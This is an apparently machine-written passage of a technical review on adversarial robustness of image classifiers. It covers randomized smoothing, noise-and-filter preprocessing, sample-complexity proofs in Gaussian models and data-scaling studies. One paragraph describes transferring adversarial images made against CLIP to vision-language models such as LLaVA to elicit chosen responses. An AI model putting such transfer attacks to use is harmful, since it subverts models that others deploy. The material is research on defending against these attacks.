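| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

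On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0, and from 9% to 17% at 3.5.

The best figures somewhat overstate SmoothAdv's advantage, because Salman and colleagues chose them from a large grid of settings, while Gaussian training has only σ to tune. A single pair of runs gives a fairer comparison. With σ = 0.25 in both runs, SmoothAdv with one noise vector per picture, two attack steps and ε = 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 43% to 53% at a radius of 0.5 and from 27% to 41% at 0.75. Clean accuracy fell only from 75% to 74%. Raising ε to 2.0 lowered clean accuracy to 53% and added just one more percentage point of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75.

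Training on ImageNet took between two and six days, depending on whether it included the attack, so the two methods did not use equal compute. Both use the same labelled pictures, so data do not explain the gain. When Salman and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures, the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 58% to 63%.

The gain in certified accuracy also reflects a real difference in robustness. Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noise alone, and these classifiers' accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv classifiers. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower limit, so the SmoothAdv classifiers are more robust, at least to L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10. Searching for adversarial examples during training therefore adds robustness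 even when noise is already present in both training and testing.

### Weak guarantees for L∞ budgets

The certificate covers all perturbations up to a given L2 radius, but most of the attacks described so far have an L∞ budget. To cover an L∞ budget of ε on an image with d values, the radius has to be at least ε√d.

For CIFAR-10, the standard budget of 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the best certified accuracy was 10% with Gaussian training and 24% with SmoothAdv. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but without a guarantee. Smoothing is more useful at small budgets. At 2/255, which needs a radius of 0.435, the best smoothed classifier of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier certified defence in their comparison.

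An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so certifying it against a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying even one picture at this radius would require noise with a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Even at 1/255, certified accuracy was only 38.2% with SmoothAdv and 28.6% with Gaussian training.

Higher resolution need not shrink the L∞ budget that the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues point out that a classifier can average each block of 2 × 2 pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the height and width of a picture thus allows twice the σ and twice the radius for the same predictions. Since √d doubles too, the L∞ budget stays the same. If σ is kept fixed, however, the budget halves.

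### Test-time noise with a filter and adversarial training

Noise at test time may help in practice even without the many votes that a certificate needs. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to each picture and then applies a bilateral filter many times, both in training and at test time. A bilateral filter smooths a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels but preserves sharp edges. The method gives no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

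They argue that noise and filtering stop different kinds of adversarial examples. If the errors near a picture form thin filaments, random noise will usually move an adversarial example out of them, but not out of a large, compact region. A filter pulls a perturbed picture back towards natural ones, which works best when the errors lie far from the clean picture.

To test the combination, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The L∞ attacks in the table have a budget of about 8/255. The last column is for expectation over transformation (EoT), an attack that averages the gradient over many noise draws.

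| Preprocessing | Clean | L∞ attack | EoT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

Under both attacks, noise followed by filtering raised scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. But the EoT attack roughly halved the scores of the networks with noise, so about half of their apparent robustness came from confusing the attacker. The experiment always used noise in both training and testing, so it cannot show how much each contributed. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, stronger noise alone did nearly as well as noise with filtering.

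Stalder and colleagues then added the preprocessing to adversarial training with generated images. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The 82-layer and 94-layer networks without preprocessing come from Bartoldson and colleagues.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
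| 28 layers | 20 million | 90.1% | 64.4% | – |
| 28 layers, preprocessing | 20 million | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| 82 layers | 150 million | 93.0% | 71.4% | – |
| 82 layers, preprocessing | 50 million | 90.1% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| 94 layers | 500 million | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |

According to the paper, its largest network with preprocessing ranks second on RobustBench by AutoAttack accuracy and third overall. It has about half the parameters of the 94-layer network and took about 35% as much compute to train. It also used a tenth as many generated images according to the results table, though the abstract gives about 15%.

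The network with random preprocessing loses its 0.6-point lead over the 94-layer network under the stricter attack, which averages gradients over noise draws. That averaging would not weaken the 94-layer network further, because a network without random preprocessing gives the same gradient every time. The fair comparison is therefore 73.0% with preprocessing against 73.7% without. The network with preprocessing also has 3.6 points lower clean accuracy, but it reaches almost the same robustness with about a third of the compute.

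The benefit also shrinks as networks grow. Under the stricter attack, preprocessing added 6.5 points to the 28-layer network but only 1.6 to the 82-layer one, although the larger network also had a third as many generated images. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn a similar transformation by themselves.

They also concede that the filter may cause some gradient masking. To check, they built an attack that computes adversarial examples on filtered pictures without noise. In their tests on 28-layer networks, which included this attack, preprocessing still raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. But the especially large gains measured with other attacks at bigger budgets disappeared, so those were probably due to masking.

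## How many examples robustness needs in a simple model

Noise training and PGD training both overfitted on CIFAR-10, which suggests a shortage of original examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a data source simple enough for exact proofs to show that robustness can require far more examples than clean accuracy does, whatever the training method.

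### Two Gaussian clouds

The source has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and an input x is a list of d numbers. One class forms a round Gaussian cloud centred on a vector θ, and the other forms an equal cloud centred on −θ:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The vector θ has length √d, as it does when every entry is +1 or −1. A larger σ makes the clouds overlap more. The learner does not know θ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. A simple way is to multiply each example by its label, so that all of them scatter around θ, and take the average:

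$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

A new input then gets the label +1 if the score w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example (n = 1) is enough for clean accuracy. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), the averaging classifier has at most 1% error with high probability. Although w is then mostly noise, the score adds up a little evidence from each of the d coordinates, and for large d the sum outweighs the noise.

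Robustness to an L∞ budget ε is harder. One example still suffices for ε up to ¼d^(−1/4), which is 0.025 for d = 10,000. From there up to ε = ¼, the averaging classifier reaches 1% robust error once n is at least a constant times ε²√d. The main theorem gives a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm. If σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and n is below a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

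the expected robust error is practically one half. A classifier that gives every input the same label does no worse. Apart from the logarithm, the number of examples needed therefore grows like ε²√d.

The theorem also covers training on noisy or adversarial copies, because making those copies from the same n examples is part of the learning algorithm. Gaussian augmentation does not change the averaging classifier's w, because the added noise averages out over many copies. In this model, a learner with fewer examples than the bound requires can become robust only with new in-distribution examples or outside knowledge of θ.

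### A case with 10,000 coordinates

If d = 10,000, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5, a typical example is about 500 from the centre of its class, while the two centres are only 200 apart.

Each entry of w is the true ±1 plus normal noise with standard deviation s = σ/√n, which is 5 for one example and 1 for 25. Three quantities determine how the classifier behaves:

1. On new inputs, y times the score averages w·θ, which is close to d = 10,000 for both values of n.
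2. The score varies from input to input with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, or about σ√(d(1 + s²)). This is 5 × 100 × √26 ≈ 2,550 for one example and 5 × 100 × √2 ≈ 707 for 25.
3. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the worst direction lowers y times the score by ε‖w‖₁.

With one example, the clean average is therefore 3.9 standard deviations above zero, and the error is about 0.004%. The theorem guarantees 1% error at this d only for σ up to about 0.93, so its constants are very loose.

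To find ‖w‖₁, flip the signs of coordinates so that every entry of θ is +1. The average absolute size of a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation s is

$$a(s)=s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-1/(2s^2)}+1-2\,\Phi(-1/s).$$

For one example this gives 5 × 0.798 × 0.980 + 0.159 = 4.07, and for 25 examples 0.798 × 0.607 + 0.683 = 1.17. The average margin under attack is d(1 − εa), which vanishes at ε = 1/a:

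$$\frac{1}{4.07}\approx 0.25,\qquad \frac{1}{1.17}\approx 0.86.$$

At that budget the attacker succeeds on about half of all inputs. The table gives the approximate error at other budgets, calculated from the same averages and standard deviations.

| Budget ε | 1 example | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 53% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | practically 0 |
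| 0.86 | practically 100% | 50% |

At ε = 0.5, the extra 24 examples take the classifier from almost always wrong to almost always right. Clean accuracy would hardly change, because it was already above 99.99% with one example.

Random changes are again far weaker than worst-case ones. At ε = 0.25, random signs typically shift the score of the one-example classifier by about 127, while the attacker shifts it by more than 10,000.

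If d rises to 1,000,000 and σ to 15.8, which keeps σ at half of d^(1/4), one example still gives about the same clean accuracy, but the margin now vanishes at ε = 0.08. Raising that ε back to 0.86 takes 250 examples instead of 25. A hundredfold increase in dimension thus requires ten times as many examples, matching the √d in the theorem. ImageNet would need seven times as many examples as CIFAR-10 if pixel count were the dimension, but neighbouring pixels are closely related, so pixel count is a poor guide to how much independent evidence a picture contains.

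### Why no algorithm escapes

The proof of the lower bound treats θ as unknown to everyone, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. It then shows that an attacker who has seen the training examples can erase everything they reveal about θ:

1. After multiplication by their labels, the n training examples are noisy copies of θ with average z̄.
2. The best estimate of θ from these copies is

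$$\hat\theta=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z.$$

3. To anyone who knows only the training examples, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian cloud centred on θ̂, and a new negative input from an equal cloud centred on −θ̂.
4. The attacker subtracts θ̂ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both clouds now have their centre at zero and are identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
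5. This attack stays within the budget if no entry of θ̂ is larger than ε.

It remains to find out how large the entries of θ̂ are. Averaged over all possible θ and training sets, each is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). With probability at least 1 − 1/d, the largest of d such entries is at most 2√(2 ln d) times the standard deviation. The attack therefore almost always fits within the budget when

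$$n\le\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}.$$

Since σ² is proportional to √d, this is the bound in the theorem. The averaging classifier depends on the same factor, √(n/(σ² + n)), and with few examples it tolerates a budget of about 1.25 times this factor.

The attacker needs no access to the classifier, and the same two perturbations work against every algorithm trained on those examples. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw on MNIST, where adversarial examples made for one network were most likely to fool another when both were trained on the same half of the data.

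The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, and it is not very informative for small cases. For d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the formula gives n ≤ 0.34ε², which is less than one example for any budget ε below 1.7. A sharper version in the same paper applies to a single example. Its lower bound on any algorithm's robust error is 44% at ε = 0.86 but practically zero at ε = 0.5. A better rule than averaging might therefore tolerate an ε above 0.25 with one example.

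### Binary inputs and the MNIST shortcut

Schmidt and colleagues also studied what they call the Bernoulli model, in which every entry of θ and of x is +1 or −1. Each entry of x equals the corresponding entry of yθ with probability ½ + τ. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, provided τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each entry agrees with its class 60% of the time, so two examples of the same class agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of their entries. A classifier built from one example has an average score of 10,000 × (0.52 − 0.48) = 400 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 100. An attacker can cancel that average with a budget of 0.04. More data helps a linear classifier only up to a point, because even one built from the exact θ has an average score of 2,000, which a budget of 0.2 cancels. Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers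 need about √d examples for budgets below such limits, as in the Gaussian model.

If the classifier first applies a non-linear step that replaces every non-negative number with +1 and every negative number with −1, it recovers the original input exactly for any ε below 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy as well. No such step can help in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there also covers non-linear classifiers.

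*It Is All About Data*, a survey of 57 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), reports that Gaussian mixtures need more examples for robustness than Bernoulli mixtures. This is true for the best possible classifiers but not for linear ones, so the number of examples needed depends on the combination of data and classifier type.

MNIST is close to the Bernoulli model because its pixels are nearly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, one that sets every pixel below ε to zero and one that does the same below 1 − ε. The modified network needed far fewer examples for robust accuracy. With filters set for ε = 0.1, even ordinary training came close to the best published robustness at that perturbation size. The filters supplied knowledge about the data that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples. They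 added no capacity, since the original network could have learned them. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

MNIST is therefore a poor test of general claims about L∞ robustness. A method that succeeds there may only have helped the network find a threshold, and the number of examples it needs may be a weak guide to the number needed for colour photographs. The MNIST comparisons of noise with FGSM are also limited evidence about the value of extra data.

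### Training sets of growing size

To see whether real data behave like the Gaussian model, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each subset had equal numbers of examples from each class, and larger subsets contained the smaller ones. They trained with PGD at several budgets, using 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two, and tested all the networks with 20-step PGD.

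For each number of examples and each test budget, they report the best accuracy over all training budgets and network sizes. This fits their question, which is how much accuracy is possible with a given amount of data rather than how well one particular network performs. The best clean accuracy usually came from ordinary training, and the best robust accuracy nearly always came from training with the largest budget.

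On all three data sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more examples than reaching the same clean accuracy. This is clearest on SVHN because it is large enough for the curves to flatten, and clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. A data set can therefore be large enough for ordinary purposes but too small for robustness, and you can't tell this from clean accuracy alone.

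In a separate run, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network with PGD on the full CIFAR-10 training set until it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly under attack. This robustness did not carry over well to test pictures, where accuracy under attack was only 47%, about 50 points lower. They write that "the standard test error is about 87%", but this is evidently the accuracy, since they describe the clean test error as good and attribute the failure to the attacks. On MNIST, test accuracy under attack was around 90%, close to the training figure.

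The network was therefore large enough, and PGD effective enough, to make it robust on the training pictures, but that robustness failed to generalize to new ones. More examples are an obvious remedy, though a different network or stronger regularization might also narrow the gap, and this run tested neither. The gain that Salman and colleagues got from unlabelled pictures suggests that the extra examples may not all need labels.

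The theorem alone doesn't establish how much data a deep network needs, because it gives a minimum number of examples without guaranteeing that ordinary training on that many will make the network robust. In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust with enough data, without any adversarial examples. But in the Bernoulli model, an ordinary linear classifier fails at moderate perturbation budgets however much data it gets, so the success of averaging does not carry over even to another simple model.

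Nor does the minimum necessarily apply to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues point out two ways around it:

- Real classes may overlap less than the Gaussian clouds do, which corresponds to a smaller σ.
- The bound is an average over all possible θ, so an algorithm could do better on real pictures if it had suitable assumptions about them built in. Convolutional layers, which look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, already supply some of this.

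Xiong and colleagues criticize the field more broadly because most of the formal results in their survey assume uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli distributions, which are unrealistic for the data sets used in practice.

### When more data can hurt

Two 2020 papers by overlapping teams challenge the idea that adversarially trained models always benefit from more data. Both examine whether extra data can reverse the loss of accuracy on clean inputs that adversarial training often causes. Because they measure performance on clean inputs, they do not contradict the finding that robust accuracy needs more examples.

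Both again use two Gaussian clouds, with mean ±μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The loss is −y(w·x), and every weight must lie between −W and W. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the difference in clean loss between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one. When ε is below μ, this gap first widens with more data and later shrinks to zero, but when ε is above μ, it widens with every added example.

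With μ = 1 and σ = 5, as above, the widening stage lasts for at least 37 examples at small budgets and at least 115 at ε = 0.9. Its length grows without limit as ε approaches μ.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, make a stronger claim about the clean loss itself. They distinguish three cases:

- Against a weak attacker, every additional example lowers the loss.
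- When ε is a little below μ, the loss falls, then rises for a while, and finally falls again.
- When ε is at least μ, every additional example beyond a certain number raises the loss.

The middle case does not hold up. The proof takes from Chen and colleagues a formula for each weight of the adversarially trained classifier,

$$w=W\,\mathrm{sign}\big(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\big),$$

where u is the average of that coordinate over the training examples, after multiplication by their labels. If u is smaller than ε in absolute value, the formula reverses the weight. That does not minimize the worst-case loss, which is −wu + ε|w|. For u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the loss is 1.5 at the formula's weight of −1, but 0.5 at +1 and 0 at a weight of zero. Adversarial training should drop such a coordinate, not reverse it.

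With the weight set to zero in these cases, the expected clean loss from one coordinate is

$$-W\mu\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

If ε is below μ, both Φ terms grow with n, so more data always lowers the clean loss and the middle case disappears. If ε is above μ, the first term shrinks as n grows, and the loss falls at first, then rises because the classifier gradually drops all its coordinates. With μ = 1, σ = 5 and ε = 1.5, the loss starts to rise after about 13 examples.

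The correction doesn't change the main conclusions of Chen and colleagues. It halves the gap between the two classifiers for every n, so the gap still widens and shrinks over the same ranges of n.

More data can therefore hurt clean performance in this model, but only when ε exceeds μ. An attacker can then move each class's cloud of points past the midpoint between the classes, so no classifier can be robust, however much data adversarial training uses.

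Min and colleagues give a second proof that does not use the faulty formula. Each of N columns contains one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ, and the classifier's boundary can have a different height in each column. If ε is greater than 2μ, protecting a positive training point requires moving the boundary below the negative point in the same column, so the classifier gets that negative point wrong. Each new column in the training data adds one such error, so clean accuracy falls as the training set grows. If ε is less than 2μ, clean error is zero with any amount of data.

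Their experiments on small problems gave less tidy results. With a single input number, μ = σ = 1 and the share of errors as the loss, the clean error rose and then fell as data was added for ε between 0.7 and 1.0, much like the middle case that the proof fails to establish. For a support vector machine with two input numbers and a mean of 1 in each, more data raised the clean test loss at ε = 0.7 but lowered it at 0.5. A higher loss does not necessarily mean more mistakes, but in these experiments more data began to do harm before the attacker was strong enough to make robustness impossible.

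## More ordinary data without adversarial examples

In the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough examples, without added noise or adversarial examples. Testing the same idea on photographs means training a network in the ordinary way on many more pictures from the same source, then attacking it with PGD. Few researchers have done this, probably because those who collect extra data for robustness nearly always use it for adversarial training.

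### Eleven times as many CIFAR-10 pictures

The closest run is a side experiment by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, so more pictures from roughly the same source exist, but without reliable labels. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Remove every picture that closely resembles a CIFAR-10 test picture.
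2. Train a classifier to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else.
3. For each of the ten classes, keep the 50,000 pictures about which this classifier is most confident.
4. Label these 500,000 pictures with a second network, trained on CIFAR-10 alone.
5. Train a new network on the old and new pictures together, with no noise and no attack.

The new network was 96.4% accurate on clean pictures, 0.4 points more than with the original 50,000 pictures and identical settings. At the standard budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 0.3% under a 20-step PGD attack and 0% under a stronger version with 40 steps and five restarts. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, put it next to an ordinary network of the same design:

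| Training pictures | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| 550,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points here instead of 0.4, so the two networks probably also differed in some training details. The extra pictures did not improve robust accuracy, though the same pictures raised it by about seven points when used in adversarial training.

However, a network could double the distance to its nearest errors and still score zero at 8/255. Measuring that distance directly, as Szegedy and colleagues did on MNIST, is more informative when robustness is low.

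The new pictures also aren't quite a fresh sample from the old source. Picking the ones with the highest confidence probably favours easy pictures. Many of those labelled as frogs or deer show something else, and Carmon and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of the new pictures don't belong to any of the ten classes.

The house-number photographs in SVHN would allow a cleaner test, because all of its roughly 73,000 core training pictures and 531,000 extra ones have real labels. Ordinary training reached 96.6% clean accuracy on the core set and 98.2% with the extra pictures added. But Carmon and colleagues report robust accuracy on SVHN only for networks with adversarial or noise-based training, so we can't tell whether the extra pictures made ordinary training more robust.

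### A rise in robustness that may not be real

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, did vary the amount of data under ordinary training, and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then on the full training sets plus pictures from a generative model. They measured the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct under attack.

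This share first fell as the data grew, then rose, and they report that it came close to 100%. It began to rise with the least data on MNIST and the most on CIFAR-10. They call the initial decline a "robustness trap", in which a moderate amount of extra data makes a network more accurate but easier to fool.

Part of the fall may come from the measure. A network with little training data gets only the easiest pictures right, and those are likely to lie far from the decision boundary.

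The rise is more doubtful. As the data grew, the networks became almost certain of their answers, and the gradient of the loss shrank towards zero. Take a network with two classes and a score z in favour of the correct one. The probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p)\,\nabla_x z.$$

If every score is multiplied by ten, each picture keeps its label and every adversarial example still works, because the sign of z doesn't change. But a z of 2 becomes 20, and 1 − p drops from 12% to about two in a billion. If 1 − p becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero and neither FGSM nor PGD has a direction to follow, so a network can appear robust merely because it is overconfident.

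This could still be gradient masking, which can arise unintentionally, although Sun, Zhu and Lin deny it because their networks contain no special defence. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which usually works on the scores instead of the probabilities, and the rise came later under that attack. In its usual form, the attack has no fixed budget, so it should nearly always succeed eventually. A high survival rate against it would be one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The result from Carmon and colleagues is better evidence because it uses real pictures and a tuned attack.

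More data can make ordinary training robust in simple problems. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) includes a regression example in which the error on perturbed inputs falls as samples are added, because the fitted function approaches the true one, which is robust. There is no evidence that half a million small photographs are enough to bring a deep network close to the true function.

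### Gradient attacks on models with millions of training images

Larger data sets do seem to help a little when the attacker's budget is very small. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets with vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The models trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, and all finished their training on ImageNet. The attacks used each model's own gradient, with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

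Every model lost accuracy, and PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM. Models trained on more images were more robust, as were larger models. With 300 million images, however, the benefit of size under PGD shrank above about 300 million parameters.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) used a different set of attacks and models. It found that prior training on ImageNet-21k, the set with 12.8 million images, made ConvNeXt and ViT networks more robust to AutoAttack but made Swin networks less robust. Without adversarial training, all the networks had poor robustness.

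An attack's success depends heavily on which model's gradient the attacker uses. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested a ResNet on PGD examples made for a vision transformer, and the reverse, using models trained on 300 million images. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, so someone who ran only this test would conclude that the models were nearly immune.

Attackers can exploit similarities between models' components. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes an attack by Zhao and colleagues on large models that answer questions about pictures. Zhao and colleagues built adversarial pictures against CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and whose first version trained on 400 million images. They then passed these pictures to the other models, combined this with repeated queries, and often got the specific response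 they wanted. Some picture-question models, such as LLaVA, use CLIP to process the picture, which probably makes such attacks easier to transfer.

### The 2025 scaling study

The broadest comparison of data sizes is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. It covers 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and six kinds of test:

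- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks laid over the picture
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes

Zimmerli and colleagues call all of these changes attacks, but none of them uses a model's gradient or searches for the worst change to a given picture. The study is therefore closer to a test of common corruptions than to the PGD experiments above, and it can't be used to compare random perturbations with optimized ones. The most harmful mask comes closest to a worst case. One CLIP model had an average attack success rate of 18.5%, but the rate was 69.8% for the heaviest circular mask, which is also the most opaque and so changes the picture more.

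The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. With D for the number of training images, the best fit was

$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}D.$$

Ten times as many images thus go with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But models with more data also tend to be larger, and the correlation between the two (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.59. A second fit includes the number of parameters P:

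$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}D-12.53\,\log_{10}P.$$

The estimated effect of data in the second fit, which includes model size, is about a seventh of that in the first. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted success rate by 13.5 points in the first fit and by 2.0 in the second, which predicts the same drop for a model 43% larger. The two fits agree if models in this collection trained on ten times the data are typically 1.6 times the size. The larger model would then account for 2.7 of the 3.16 points that the first fit attributes to ten times the data.

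The second fit gives a better estimate of the effect of data alone, but it still doesn't fully isolate that effect. Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two variables by converting them into principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the variables. If the fit keeps both components, as it seems to, this gives the same result as ordinary regression. The fit also doesn't account for how each model was trained or who selected its images.

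Pairs of models with nearly the same design suggest a larger effect. For MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP with its own method of selecting images, the success rate fell from 27.1% with 400 million images to 24.3% with 2.5 billion, or 3.5 points per tenfold increase. For BEiTv2, a vision transformer, adding ImageNet-21k to the training data raised the number of images from 1.2 million to 14 million and lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. These are only two pairs, and half of the BEiTv2 gain comes from two of the 24 tests, but 0.46 points still looks too low for models of a fixed size.

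### Volume and variety

A larger web collection contains more pictures of the usual kind, but also drawings, odd viewpoints and categories that ImageNet lacks. The gains above could come from the added quantity or the added variety. The results on individual tests give some indication of which. The table shows attack success rates for the same two pairs, so lower is better.

| Test | BEiTv2, 1.2 million | BEiTv2, 14 million | MetaCLIP, 400 million | MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion |
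|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue | 7.7% | 7.9% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Random brightness | 5.8% | 5.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Most severe corruptions | 36.2% | 31.1% | 51.6% | 45.5% |
| Paintings, sketches and so on | 35.2% | 30.8% | 9.5% | 8.3% |

MetaCLIP trained on hundreds of times as many images as the first BEiTv2 model and has five times the parameters. It is far better on the test of paintings and sketches but clearly worse on every other test in the table. If the amount of data alone explained its lead, it should have been ahead on all of them. The comparison is uneven because BEiTv2 had trained on ImageNet's own classes while MetaCLIP had to choose among captions, but that can hardly explain why MetaCLIP leads on only one test.

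Across all 36 models, too, the success rate fell most steeply on paintings and sketches as training data increased. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that this is because large collections include such pictures but few with artificial noise or blur. If so, web-scale data helps most when the test images resemble some in the training set. Web collections are unlikely to contain many PGD perturbations made for a model that has not yet been trained.

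Careful selection can also make up for having far fewer images. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 10.3%. A SigLIP2 model of almost the same size, trained on 155 times as many images, came close but did no better. But selection can also do harm. A CLIP model trained on two billion images that had passed a quality filter coped well with colour changes, but the heaviest circular mask fooled it on 87.7% of pictures, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the larger MetaCLIP set. The filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

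Across the whole collection, models trained on web-crawled images had success rates about 6.6 points higher than other models trained on the same number of images. Most of the web-crawled models seem to have learned from captions, so the gap may reflect the training method as much as the images.

Robustness can change even when the number of pictures and their subjects stay the same. Zimmerli and colleagues cite *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), which showed that altering all the pictures in ways that preserve their meaning can strongly affect robust accuracy, even after retraining on the altered pictures. It also found that the size of the training set mattered more for the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks than for ordinary ones.

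A little training on the right kind of altered pictures can improve robustness more than a great many ordinary pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for three more passes over ImageNet, with a light geometric mask on half of the pictures. This raised its accuracy from 26.2% to 87.2% on ten easy classes covered by a different and much more opaque mask. A DINOv2 model with three times the parameters, trained on over a hundred times as many images, reached 86.5%, and six people averaged more than 93%. The gain did not carry over to masks in new colours.

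Results for rotations and shifts are similar. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried 2,511 combinations on each image and found that even models trained on 300 million images were vulnerable to the worst of them. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used the same type of search to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.2%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies raised this to 67.7%, and training on the worst of ten random copies raised it to 73.9%. Unlike training on random pixel noise, training on random rotations and shifts provides most of the improvement, because these transformations have only three adjustable numbers and random draws often come close to the worst case.

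### What a controlled experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of dataset size, an experimenter would draw random subsets of different sizes from one large pool and train the same network on each, with the same method and source of labels. SVHN's 604,000 labelled pictures are enough for this. Mixing the core and extra pictures before drawing the subsets would keep the larger subsets from also being easier.

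A model trained on a larger dataset also gets more updates in the same number of passes, so it would be worth running the comparison once with equal passes and once with equal updates.

To test the effect of variety, researchers must instead keep the number of pictures the same and change the number of sources or categories. They could add 500,000 pictures from the old source to one network's training set and 500,000 from a new source to another's, then compare the two networks.

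Each network would then be tested with PGD using its own gradients, at several budgets starting well below 8/255, and with an attack on the scores in case overconfidence hides the gradient. Robust accuracy at the standard budget may be zero for all the networks, so it would be best to record the smallest perturbation that fools each one.

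## Adding real and generated images to adversarial training

A CIFAR-10 network given half a million extra images in ordinary training still had almost no robust accuracy. Adding the same images to adversarial training improves robustness a great deal. Images from a generative model do too, which is harder to explain because that model was trained only on the original 50,000 images.

### Robust self-training

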